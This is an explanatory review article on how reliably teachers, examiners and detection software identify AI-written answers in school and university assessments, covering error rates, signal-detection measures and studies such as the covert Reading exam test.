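# Telling AI-written from human-written answers in assessments, and how reliable markers are at it

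## What is a marker deciding when asked who wrote an answer?

Detecting AI-written answers means working out, usually from the finished text alone, whether a student or a language model wrote a piece of assessed work. Schools and universities have routinely had to try this since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The job falls mostly to markers, here meaning anyone who grades or judges an answer, whether a teacher, lecturer, examiner or teaching assistant. Some also use an AI detector, software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written.

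A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, give the example that "mat" is much more likely than "neutrino" to follow "the cat sat on the". By repeating such predictions, a model can write an essay in seconds. Invigilators can keep students from using one in an exam hall, but not in coursework or in the take-home exams that universities adopted in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed the halls. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, concluded in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge those assessments are meant to test.

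*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates polled in the UK had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Only 12% had put its text directly into something they handed in, up from 3% in the 2024 survey. So a marker who asks only whether a student used AI learns very little, because the answer is nearly always yes.

Plagiarism software compares an essay with a database, and a match gives the marker a source document as evidence of copying. An essay from a language model is often a new composition, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) points out that such an essay has no close match in any database. The marker therefore has to infer its origin from the text.

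### Resemblance, source and conduct

A marker who says an essay "looks like ChatGPT" may mean that the text resembles machine writing, that a model produced it, or that this student did not produce it under the stated rules. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical essay on detection, arranges these claims in a chain of increasingly strong inferences, splitting the last into what the student did and whether that broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence or assumptions.

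Resemblance is the only one of these that a marker can observe on the page, and human prose can resemble a model's for innocent reasons. Someone writing in a second language may rely on familiar constructions, and technical subjects encourage standard phrasing. As long as people sometimes write the way models do, resemblance can make a machine source more probable but can't prove it. Schnell shows that where the two kinds of writing overlap, even a perfect judge must make some errors, and that a quantity called total variation distance determines how many.

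Even if a marker knew that a model had produced a certain paragraph, they would still need to find out how it got into the essay and whether the assignment allowed it. A student can be the author of an essay in every ordinary sense and still have used forbidden help, while another can run a permitted grammar tool over a draft and stay within the rules.

Schnell's own paper is deliberately hard to classify as human-written or AI-written. The model GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, corrected the mathematics, rewrote most sections, and then had another model help with the language in some of the rewritten sections. We know this because Schnell kept a record and published it. A reader could not have worked out who did what from the final wording alone, and labelling the paper either "human" or "AI" would have been misleading.

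A marker also has only the submitted essay to judge from, unless someone talks to the student. Schnell contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both, and can follow up a strange answer with another question.

### Ideas and wording

Even the middle claim, that a model produced the text, is less definite than it sounds, because the ideas and the words can each come from a person or a model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims and how they are organised, and distinguishes these from the words that express them.

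| | A person chose the words | A model chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| **A person had the ideas** | Fully human essay | Student's own argument, polished by a model |
| **A model had the ideas** | Model's outline, written up by the student | Fully generated essay |

Hardly any institution would accept an essay generated entirely by AI. Cases where AI polishes a student's argument, or a student writes up an AI's outline, are harder to judge. A rule against AI text would prohibit the first but allow the second, while a rule that the ideas must be the student's own would do the reverse.

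Detectors also differ in whether they respond to wording or to ideas. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared Pangram 4, a commercial detector that responds to wording, with their own detector of the same name, which works from an outline of the document and so responds mainly to ideas. Pangram flagged all of 50 fully generated stories, and IdeaLens flagged 96%. The researchers then had computer science students and staff write 50 stories from scratch, working from outlines of the AI stories. Pangram flagged 8% of these and IdeaLens 68%. When a model had rewritten human essays but kept their content, Pangram flagged 94% and IdeaLens 3%. Pangram flagged 55% of human essays even when a model had made only minor corrections. Whether flagging a rewritten or corrected essay is a success or a false alarm depends on how the student was allowed to use AI.

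The same confusion turns up outside education. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as wholly AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor responsible defended the piece on the ground that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument. The accusation concerned the words and the defence concerned the ideas, so neither met the other. (IdeaLens, for what it is worth, flagged the ideas as well.)

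Teachers and students also disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023), in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays*, asked American high school teachers and students to rate uses of ChatGPT from −10 (really bad) to +10 (really good). Both groups disapproved of handing in a ChatGPT essay, the teachers at −8.4 and the students at −5.9. But when a student writes an essay and then has ChatGPT improve its vocabulary or structure, the teachers gave −2.4 and the students +1.6, so the groups disagreed about whether this was wrong. British undergraduates seem more willing to accept ideas from AI than wording. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 46% thought it acceptable to have AI suggest ideas for research, and 23% thought it acceptable to have AI generate text and then edit it. Arguably, borrowing ideas should be the less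 acceptable of the two in any assignment meant to test reasoning.

An institution therefore has to state which combinations of human and AI writing it forbids before anyone can say whether a detector or a marker classified an essay correctly. Many have not done so clearly. The Office for Students found that students are frequently unsure whether and how they may use AI in assessed work, and HEPI's *The perfect storm*, which discusses a report about UK universities, describes a range of institutional responses.

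An experiment in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) shows how much detection depends on which uses of AI are allowed. Gehring and Paaßen collected essays at eight levels of student contribution. These ranged from essays written entirely by students, through essays that a model had lightly corrected or rewritten, to essays that a model had generated from a summary of a student's points or from the task alone, and finally to generated essays that another program had reworked. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70b, both now old. Gehring and Paaßen then tested four detectors under different rules about which essays were acceptable, holding wrongful flags to 5% of the acceptable ones. The best detector caught 91% of the forbidden essays when only fully human work was allowed, but 39% when a model could also correct or rewrite a student's own text. Newer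 detectors would score differently, but their scores would still depend on the rule, since nothing else changed between these two measurements.

When Desai and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram, they did not score it on human ideas in AI wording, because the test collections and the company define AI editing differently. The collections count any human text that has passed through a model as AI wording, even in one set where the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only once the editing passes a threshold. Every published accuracy figure depends on some such definition, and a marker who relies on the figure adopts the definition, usually without having seen it.

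From here on, an AI-written answer is one whose wording came from a language model with little or no human rewriting. An AI-assisted answer is one where a person and a model each contributed some of the ideas or wording.

### One hundred answers

Once the rule is fixed, mistakes can be counted. In this invented example, a marker reads 100 answers, 20 of them AI-written, and sorts them into two piles.

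| | Marker calls it AI-written | Marker calls it human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really AI-written** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Really human-written** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-written answers that the marker correctly identifies, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written answers that the marker wrongly calls AI-written, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, and neither gives the chance that an accused student is guilty. That chance is the positive predictive value, the share of accusations that are correct, here 14 out of 22, or about 64%.

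The base rate is the share of answers that really are AI-written, here 20%. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct, here 14 plus 72, or 86%.

Accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, is a poor guide to a marker's skill when the base rate is far from a half. A marker who never suspected anybody would be 80% accurate on this pile. Scarfe and colleagues slipped 63 AI-written submissions among 1,134 from real students; if every real student had written unaided, a marker who suspected nobody would have been about 95% accurate. Accuracy also changes with the base rate when the marker's true and false positive rates stay the same. If half the pile were AI-written, the accuracy of the marker in the table would drop from 86% to 80%.

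Calibration is how closely a marker's confidence matches how often they are right, and it is separate from accuracy. Suppose the marker was 90% confident in each of ten of those 22 accusations. If the marker were well calibrated, about nine of the ten would be correct. If only six were, the marker would be overconfident, and anyone who relied on that confidence would be misled. Waltzer and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every choice and found that it did not predict whether the choice was right.

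### What a test of markers measures

Researchers have tested markers in three main ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

In an unprompted test, markers grade as usual without knowing that anyone has planted AI-written answers. Scarfe and colleagues ran one at the University of Reading, submitting unedited GPT-4 answers through 33 fake student accounts to take-home exams in five psychology modules. This design shows what happens in ordinary marking, including whether markers become suspicious at all. The researchers can calculate a true positive rate because they know which answers they planted, but they cannot calculate a clean false positive rate. The real students were working at home and could also have used AI, so when a marker suspects one of them, nobody can be certain whether the marker is wrong.

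A prompted test asks people outright which texts are AI-written. In one version, they judge essays one at a time, as teachers did in *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024). If the researchers are sure of every essay's origin, they can calculate both error rates. But those rates depend on how willing the judge is to accuse as well as how well the judge can tell AI and human writing apart, and a teacher with nothing at stake in an experiment may accuse more freely than one who would have to face the student. No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* acknowledges another difference from the classroom, which is that its judges did not know the students. A teacher who has seen a pupil write in class might notice a sudden change of style.

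In the other version, the marker sees two essays side by side, one by a student and one by a model, and decides which one the model wrote. Waltzer and colleagues gave 69 teachers six such pairs each in early 2023. Each essay was a paragraph of four to six sentences, and the students had written theirs by hand under supervision, so there was no doubt about who wrote them. The teachers chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

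Someone comparing a pair of answers knows that one is machine-written and only has to pick the more machine-like of the two. A marker with a single essay has to decide how suspicious it must look before they call it AI-written. Where they set that threshold affects both how often they wrongly accuse students and how often they miss AI-written work. The result above therefore can't be read as a 30% error rate for single essays, or as evidence that teachers would wrongly accuse three students in ten.

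Psychologists who study perception have a standard model for this, in which every essay gives the marker some degree of suspicion, higher on average for AI-written essays. Moving the threshold for calling an essay AI-written from strict to lenient traces out a curve of true positive rates against false positive rates. Under reasonable assumptions, the area under that curve equals the percentage correct in a forced choice between two essays, as *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* notes for experiments on vision. So a score of 70% on pairs corresponds to a whole curve, and a marker with that score could have the true and false positive rates at any point on it.

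With one more assumption we can work out the points. Let suspicion follow a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of essay. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is known as *d′*, and *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space* gives the usual formula:

*d′* = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. In a forced choice between two essays, *d′* equals √2 × *z*(proportion correct), since the judge is comparing two uncertain impressions instead of one. For 70% correct that comes to 1.414 × 0.524, or about 0.74. Putting 0.74 back into the formula gives these combinations:

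| False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% |

All five rows describe markers with the same ability to tell the essays apart. A marker who accuses only 1 honest student in 100 misses nearly all the AI-written work, and catching three quarters of that work means accusing half the honest students. A marker who considered false accusations and missed AI essays equally bad would judge about 64% of the essays correctly if half were AI-written.

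These figures come from a model, and nobody has observed them in teachers. If suspicion varies more among human essays than among AI-written ones, which seems plausible given how much students vary, the same 70% would produce a different table. The 70% is also an average over many teachers, some of whom may have been much better than others. Seeing a student's answer and the machine's answer to the same question side by side may have helped the teachers. If so, a marker with only one essay would do worse than the table implies.

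## Do markers notice AI-written answers when nobody has warned them?

Examiners usually do not know whether a model wrote any of the scripts they are marking, unlike the teachers in the paired test. Scarfe and colleagues tested this situation at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 by submitting GPT-4's answers to real psychology exams without telling the markers. The markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI-written submissions and missed the other 59 (94%).

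### The Reading exams

Three of the five modules had a short-answer paper, which gave students two and a half hours to answer four of six questions in up to 200 words each. The other two asked for one 1,500-word essay within eight hours. Students sat all the exams at home and could use their notes, books and the internet, but university rules did not allow AI.

The researchers gave GPT-4 each exam question with a one-sentence instruction that set a length and asked for references to the literature. They discarded no answers, and when two invented students had to answer the same question, they pressed "regenerate" for a second answer. Their only edits were to delete reference lists, join essays that arrived in two or three parts, and vary the formatting. They kept AI scripts to about 5% of each pile because they had to pay for the extra marking and a larger batch of unedited answers might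 have looked suspiciously alike.

The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students, and the scripts were anonymous. Nobody had told the markers about the planted scripts, but they knew about ChatGPT, and in debriefing sessions afterwards virtually all said they had been aware of the threat from AI. Their department's standard guidance on misconduct was to look out for answers that seemed too good for an undergraduate in a timed exam, material the module had not taught, and citations that did not support the claims. The marking software had no AI detector, but a few markers had pasted suspicious answers into online detectors or put the exam questions to ChatGPT to see what it produced.

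Scarfe and colleagues counted a script as detected if a marker reported it for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, whether or not the report mentioned AI. Markers made four such reports, two of which mentioned AI. If only those two count as detections, 97% of the AI scripts went undetected.

| Module | Exam | Real scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged | Chance that the AI group outscored an equal number of students |
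|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first module | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 1, second module | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 2, first module | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 2, second module | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19% |

With only four of the 63 scripts flagged, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15% (95% confidence interval). The figures also don't show that essays are harder to catch than short answers. All four flags were on short-answer papers, but that would happen about a quarter of the time if the flags were distributed at random.

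More importantly, Scarfe and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,134 real scripts the markers flagged. If the markers also flagged around 6% of these, the flags had nothing to do with who wrote the answers. If they flagged almost none, they could tell the difference to some extent but seldom acted on it.

On average, the AI scripts also scored just over half a degree class above the students' scripts, where most classes of passing degree at British universities are ten percentage points wide. In one first-year module the gap was nearly a full class. Only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI mark for their module.

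The last column of the table comes from resampling. For each module, the researchers randomly drew as many real scripts as there were AI scripts and checked which group had the higher median mark, repeating this 100,000 times. Their overall figure of 83.4%, often quoted in news reports and later papers, is about the average of the five modules but doesn't describe any one of them. The AI group nearly always had the higher median in four modules, but usually had the lower one in the final-year module.

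That weaker result fits the idea that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but it rests on three essays, and the researchers were cautious about drawing conclusions from it. Markers flagged none of the three, despite giving them lower marks.

### Eight essays in a national assessment

No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, tried something similar on a much larger scale in 2023. About 50,000 Year 4 pupils, aged eight or nine, had written about whether to ban mobile phones for under-13s. The organisation invented an extra school and gave it eight ChatGPT essays, which friends and their children copied out by hand. This was not a true unprompted test, because the teachers knew that eight fakes were in circulation and there was a prize for finding one. But they were busy judging which of two scripts was better, and almost every script they saw was a child's own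 work. They flagged suspected fakes with the button they normally used for comments.

The study involved 12,595 teachers. The eight ChatGPT essays appeared in 112 judgements, each by a different teacher. Two of those teachers flagged an essay, and both flagged the same one, a comic piece in the style of Harry Potter. Teachers raised 107 flags in all, so 105 were wrong. Two children's scripts received four flags each, more than any ChatGPT essay.

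It would be easy to conclude from the 105 wrong flags that the teachers were accusing children at random. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Each ChatGPT essay came up 14 times on average, in a shared pool of 14,083 scripts. If the others came up about as often, teachers looked at children's work nearly 200,000 times and wrongly flagged it about once in 1,900 viewings. They flagged the ChatGPT essays once in 56. Wrong flags outnumbered right ones because the fakes were so rare. Still, both correct flags went to a joke essay, and nobody flagged any of the four that ChatGPT had written from the same prompt as the pupils. All four scored in the top 7% of the pool, according to No More Marking's *How good is ChatGPT at writing essays?*

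### Why ordinary marking catches so little

The 6% detection rate at Reading reflects markers' willingness to report a script as well as their ability to notice AI writing, because a script counted as detected only if a marker reported it. A marker who felt uneasy about an answer but gave it 68 without reporting it would count as having missed it.

The curve worked out earlier from Waltzer and colleagues' paired test can be used to estimate what a more cautious marker would catch. A marker who was as good as those teachers at telling AI writing from student writing, but who wrongly accused only 1% of honest students, would catch about 6% of AI-written essays, the same share as at Reading. The match is partly luck, since the texts and markers were different and nobody knows the false positive rate at Reading. But the Reading markers need not have been any worse than the teachers at telling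 the two kinds of writing apart. They may just have wanted to be very sure before reporting anyone.

*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that academics hold back from reporting suspected AI use because they have no independent way to check. Peter Scarfe, quoted by the news site DESIblitz, called suspected AI use "near impossible to prove" and said that staff also worry about accusing students falsely. Official case numbers look consistent with this. Staff at Queen's University Belfast reported no suspected AI cases in 2022–23 or 2023–24, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*. Imperial College London's *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases* lists 4 for 2023–24 and 14 for the following year. Patchy record-keeping could also produce low numbers, so they are weak evidence of what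 individual markers suspected.

A marker with a rubric is checking whether an answer meets the aims of the module, and much of what earns marks is the fluent, well-organised prose that a model produces. When only one script in twenty is AI-written, most scripts give the marker no reason to think about authorship. Moderation was unlikely to help at Reading, because moderators read a random selection of scripts plus any that had failed or been flagged by the first marker. An unflagged AI script with a good mark would reach a moderator only by chance.

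Anonymous marking takes away another clue, because a marker who has only a candidate number can't compare the script with the student's earlier work. The marker can still compare parts of the script with each other, which can be enough to raise suspicion. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes a first-year course in which teaching assistants began flagging essays within a week of starting to mark. One noticed that part of an essay read like a postgraduate's work and the rest like a first-year's. The course also had Turnitin's AI detector, so it is hard to know how much the assistants would have caught by reading alone.

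Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education*, ran a test similar to the Reading one, except that they warned the markers. They had considered keeping the test secret, but decided that staff given extra marking should be able to opt out. In spring 2023, at a private university in Southeast Asia, they added one GPT-4 submission to each of 22 business assignments, alongside 963 submissions from real students. The 15 markers knew there were AI-written submissions, were told to report anything they suspected, and could see Turnitin's estimate of how much of each submission was AI-written. They reported 12 of the 22 GPT-4 submissions.

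That is far better than 4 in 63, even though the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to write in simpler English and make grammatical mistakes. But two of the 12 detections are weak evidence, because the markers recognised the invented student. The other reports largely matched Turnitin's scores. Markers reported eight of the ten submissions that Turnitin scored at 75% AI or more, and two of the other ten that received a grade. The Turnitin score, which markers could see, may therefore have influenced them more than the warning did. Markers also reported some real students, but the university kept the number confidential, so nobody can tell how many false accusations accompanied the extra detections. The Open University found that training its markers raised both correct detections and false positives, as one would expect if training made them more suspicious.

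### Would it happen elsewhere, or now?

The Reading result comes from one department, and psychology markers may not be typical. At least one later covert test covered another field, though it was much smaller. In 2024 Kenneth Deans and three colleagues enrolled ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in an online master's course in health administration in South Carolina. It wrote essays, took quizzes and joined class discussions, and neither staff nor classmates realised it was an AI. It finished with 99.36%, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *ChatGPT Completes Graduate-Level College Course Undetected* (2025).

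This result is less dramatic than it sounds. Newton points out in *An AI Chatbot Took A Graduate Course And Got An A* that the class average was 97.70%, so a near-perfect student was not unusual. The press release says that no AI-detection system in place caught the work, but the researchers had never confirmed that the university was using one. They had also checked ChatGPT's citations, and invented references were one of the things that made markers at Reading suspicious. Because the test used only one invented student, it adds another case in which nobody noticed but gives no useful estimate of how often that happens.

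Business studies provides firmer support. In *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025) gave markers at two other British universities a mixture of student work, student work modified by ChatGPT 3.5, and work it had generated entirely, and the markers could not reliably tell them apart. The markers knew that some of the work was AI-written, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Human Graders Do Not Spot AI, Authentic Assessments Are No Shield*, and there is little reason to expect markers without that warning to do better. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) reports that only one of the graders who marked AI-written proofs for a university course said they had been suspicious. A later blind test, *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), does not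 bear on the question. The researchers slipped AI scripts into eight first-year exams but deliberately disguised them, because they were interested only in the marks.

The age of the model is a more serious problem. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so 6% isn't a reliable estimate of the detection rate in 2026, and it isn't obvious whether the rate has risen or fallen. Models that can search the web invent fewer references, so markers have lost one of their better clues, but they have also read three more years of AI prose.

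Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate was, if anything, too high, because real cheats would edit the model's output. They are probably right about students who edit carefully. But a careless student who drops a few generated paragraphs into their own essay may be easier to catch than one who submits only generated text, because the style changes partway through. The Reading scripts did not mix human and machine writing in this way.

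Some of the "real" scripts at Reading may also have been AI-written, which Scarfe and colleagues thought very likely. They mention that the University of Glasgow logged over 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023, although a connection could be for anything. Survey answers are more direct evidence. In research by Paustian and Slinger, cited in *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025), 39% of students admitted using AI to answer exam or quiz questions and 7% admitted having it write whole assignments.

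None of this changes the 94%, because the researchers knew which scripts they had planted. It does affect the comparison of marks, probably by making the model's lead look too small. If a fifth of the scripts students submitted had been AI-written and had earned the same marks as the planted ones, a measured gap of five points would mean a gap of just over six between the model and students working alone. Hidden AI use could also have made the planted scripts stand out less, because there would have been others like them.

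When enough students use AI, though, the marks of a whole class can look wrong even if no single script does. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, set a take-home midterm that he considered harder than usual. The average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier classes, and 40 students got full marks. Austin (2026) reports in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* that Serrano also thought many answers had a "very convoluted style", and that ChatGPT gave similar ones. Serrano moved the final exam into a supervised room. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine more did not turn up, and the rest averaged 48. Some of that fall must come from losing their notes and unlimited time, so it doesn't show how many had cheated. Serrano also couldn't tell from the midterm average which of the 40 perfect papers were honest.

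## How accurate are teachers when they are asked to pick out the AI-written essays?

Teachers are better at spotting AI-written essays when they are told to look for them. In most tests of this kind, they are right between 55% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They can see some difference between the two kinds of writing, but not enough to make an accusation safe. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that the researchers who ran the paired test of early 2023 said scores would be well above 90% if the task were easy.

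### Two essays side by side

Waltzer and colleagues also gave that test to 140 high school students, who scored 62%, compared with 70% for the 69 teachers. The essays explained either why literature matters or what a proverb means. The researchers corrected spelling and punctuation in the student-written essays so that mistakes would not reveal who wrote them.

English teachers did no better than teachers of other subjects, and experience with ChatGPT made no clear difference. Of all the teachers, 16% got all six pairs right. If every teacher had a 70% chance of getting each pair right, about 12% would get all six by luck, so the perfect scores are not much evidence that some teachers are better at this than others.

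The quality of the student's essay did matter. Two other teachers had graded the student essays in advance, and the ones people mistook for ChatGPT's had slightly higher grades (86.7 on average, against 85.5). Many teachers said they had guessed that the better-written essay was ChatGPT's, a method that fails when the student writes well.

The result also held at college level. Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman (2024), in *Can you spot the bot?*, used short answers from a supervised psychology exam and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, both from January 2023. The 140 college instructors were right 70% of the time and the 145 undergraduates 60%. About half the instructors taught psychology, but knowing the subject did not help. ChatGPT was right 63% of the time on the same identification task.

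These texts were only a few sentences long, and longer ones might be easier to identify. Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested full German term papers in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*. They paired each paper with a ChatGPT-3.5 version that had the same title and outline, then gave two pairs to each of 35 medical and humanities experts at a German university, who had a week to decide. The experts were right in 48 of 69 decisions, again 70%. With so few decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 79%, so length may still help a little. Familiarity with the topic made no visible difference, as the experts scored 68% on the more familiar topics and 72% on the less familiar ones.

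### One essay at a time

Markers rarely have a second essay, known to be AI-written or student-written, to compare with the one they are judging. Fleckenstein and colleagues showed teachers four essays one at a time, two by an early version of ChatGPT and two by 11th-graders in Germany and Switzerland who were writing in English as a foreign language. The researchers gave ChatGPT the scoring guide for the TOEFL, a standard English test, and asked for one weak essay and one good one, to match the student essays.

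The first group consisted of 89 trainee teachers, who knew that half the essays were AI-written. They identified 45.1% of the AI-written essays and wrongly called 46.3% of the student essays AI-written. They suspected both kinds about equally often, so their judgments did not help to tell the two apart.

The second group were 200 experienced teachers, all native English speakers, who knew only that some of the essays were AI-written. They identified 37.8% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 27.0% of the student-written ones. This is slightly better than guessing, because the teachers flagged about a third of all the essays, and flagging a third at random would have caught a third of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged a third of the student-written ones.

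Those averages hide a large difference between weak and good essays:

| Essays judged by experienced teachers | AI-written essays identified | Student essays wrongly called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Good | 64.5% | 37.0% |

Teachers assumed that weak essays came from students, so a student who asked an AI for a mediocre essay would rarely have been caught. They had some ability to tell good AI-written essays from good student essays, but they also called more than a third of the good student essays AI-written, over twice the rate for weak student essays.

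All 200 teachers saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so the 37.8% is the average of only two results: 11% of teachers correctly identified one essay and 64.5% the other. A different pair might have produced a very different figure. The student essays are less of a concern because the researchers drew them at random from a large collection.

In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024) used many more AI texts and far fewer judges. Five markers who had worked on a physics module at Durham University each read 60 submissions, each made up of five essays of up to 300 words on the history and philosophy of physics. Students had written half the submissions before ChatGPT's release, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had written the other half. The markers graded each submission as a whole and then chose one of four verdicts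 on who had written it.

| Verdict | Share of these submissions that were by students |
|---|---|
| Definitely human | 62% |
| Probably human | 51% |
| Probably AI | 48% |
| Definitely AI | 33% |

The five markers were right 57% to 68% of the time, counting "probably" and "definitely" alike. Students had written a third of the work the markers called "definitely AI". The test had an even split between AI and human work. In an ordinary pile with fewer AI-written submissions, students would have written a larger share of the work called "definitely AI".

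Experiments with other kinds of coursework give similar results. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on excerpts resembling German theses. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review by Ramos (2026), reports that the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. *DEDICAITE* reports a larger experiment, in which 295 university teachers each judged one academic text, written by a student or by ChatGPT-4.0. They were right about 58% of the AI texts and 72% of the human ones.

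Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, gave each of 28 medical educators four written reflections on clinical placements. Overall, they identified 57% of the GPT-4 reflections and 79% of the students'. A student had written the opening section of every reflection, so the educators could compare it with the rest, and the GPT-4 reflections were about 30% longer on average. An ordinary marker might not have these clues.

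### Why the figures differ

According to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), the existing experiments are incomparable in almost every respect, and we can only guess whether the genre, the people tested, the presentation, the language or the model explains the mixed results. That is fair, but we can remove one of the differences by calculating *d′* for both kinds of test. *d′* is the gap in average suspicion between AI-written and human-written texts, and it is 0 when judges cannot tell them apart.

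| Experiment | AI-written texts identified | Human texts wrongly called AI-written | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleckenstein and colleagues, trainees | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues, experienced teachers | 38% | 27% | 0.3 |
| Fiedler and Döpke | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Waltzer and colleagues, teachers | 70% of pairs correct | – | 0.7 |
| Doru and colleagues | 70% of pairs correct | – | 0.7 |
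| *DEDICAITE* | 58% | 28% | 0.8 |
| Wraith and colleagues | 57% | 21% | 1.0 |

Measured by *d′*, the 295 teachers who judged single texts did about as well as those who judged pairs. They were right less often, about 65% of the time compared with 70%, because judging single texts is harder. The experienced teachers who identified only 38% of AI-written essays also look less unusual when only the good essays are counted, with a *d′* of 0.7. These values depend on the bell-curve model, and the samples are too small for a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 to mean much.

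Some of the remaining variation in accuracy may come from what else the judge has read. Twelve of the medical educators received two student reflections and two by GPT-4, and they were right 77% of the time. Eight received only student work and were right 69% of the time, while the eight who received only GPT-4's work were right 53% of the time. The groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests that judges are more accurate when they read both kinds, even without knowing which is which.

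Knowing the subject made little difference wherever researchers checked, but knowing the assignment may matter more. Kurt, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, tested three teachers on work from a writing course they had all taught. Each judged 30 summaries of a newspaper article, half written by students before ChatGPT's release and half by GPT-4o, and on average they were right 82% of the time. They remembered the exercises that led up to the assignment and knew how students usually handled them. Three teachers are too few to establish an accuracy rate, but teachers marking their own courses have the same kind of knowledge, which markers in most of these experiments lacked.

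Teachers' scores did not fall steadily with newer models. They scored 70% against the ChatGPT of early 2023, 57% to 68% against GPT-4 in Durham, and 82% against GPT-4o in Iowa. The texts and the teachers changed as well, so these scores don't show that newer models are easier to spot, but they do count against the assumption that newer models must be harder to spot. In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five heavy users, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles, which also counts against that assumption.

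None of these experiments used a model that is current at the end of 2026, so their figures can't be taken as today's detection rate. *How L2 Teachers Identify and Respond to GenAI-Generated Essays* (Li, 2026) returns to the problem of weak essays. Teachers of Chinese as a second language judged 12 essays, and the prompt for the weakest AI essays specified frequent mistakes in characters, vocabulary and grammar. Li's February 2026 release contains materials and data but no findings.

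### Is this really no better than chance?

Ramos concludes that people in general do not tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. The April 2026 review covers 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. Ramos sorted 22,541 search results by relevance and stopped after the first 1,200, having found no eligible studies in the last hundred.

Seventeen of the 30 studies count as failures because their authors expressed doubt that people could beat chance, so the count depends on how researchers described their results. A study with 67% accuracy counts as a failure, while one with 61% is among the six counted as successes. Fiedler and Döpke's study also counts as a failure, although its lecturers did slightly better than chance.

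The lowest figure in the group is 28%, the share of machine translations that 20 language instructors recognised. As with the 37.8% above, a true positive rate below half doesn't show that judges are worse than guessing, because they may just be reluctant to flag a text.

Ramos also tested whether the 95% confidence interval around each accuracy figure lay wholly above 50%, and only 2 of the 24 results on text passed. But Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of people, ignoring how many texts each person judged. A group that is right 70% of the time therefore needs at least 25 members to pass, and a group that is right 60% of the time needs 97. A panel of three would fail even with a perfect score. In one of the studies, two raters of personal statements were right 97% and 99% of the time, yet the lower end of their interval is about a third. The 2 in 24 therefore reflects the size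 of the panels as much as the ability of the people on them.

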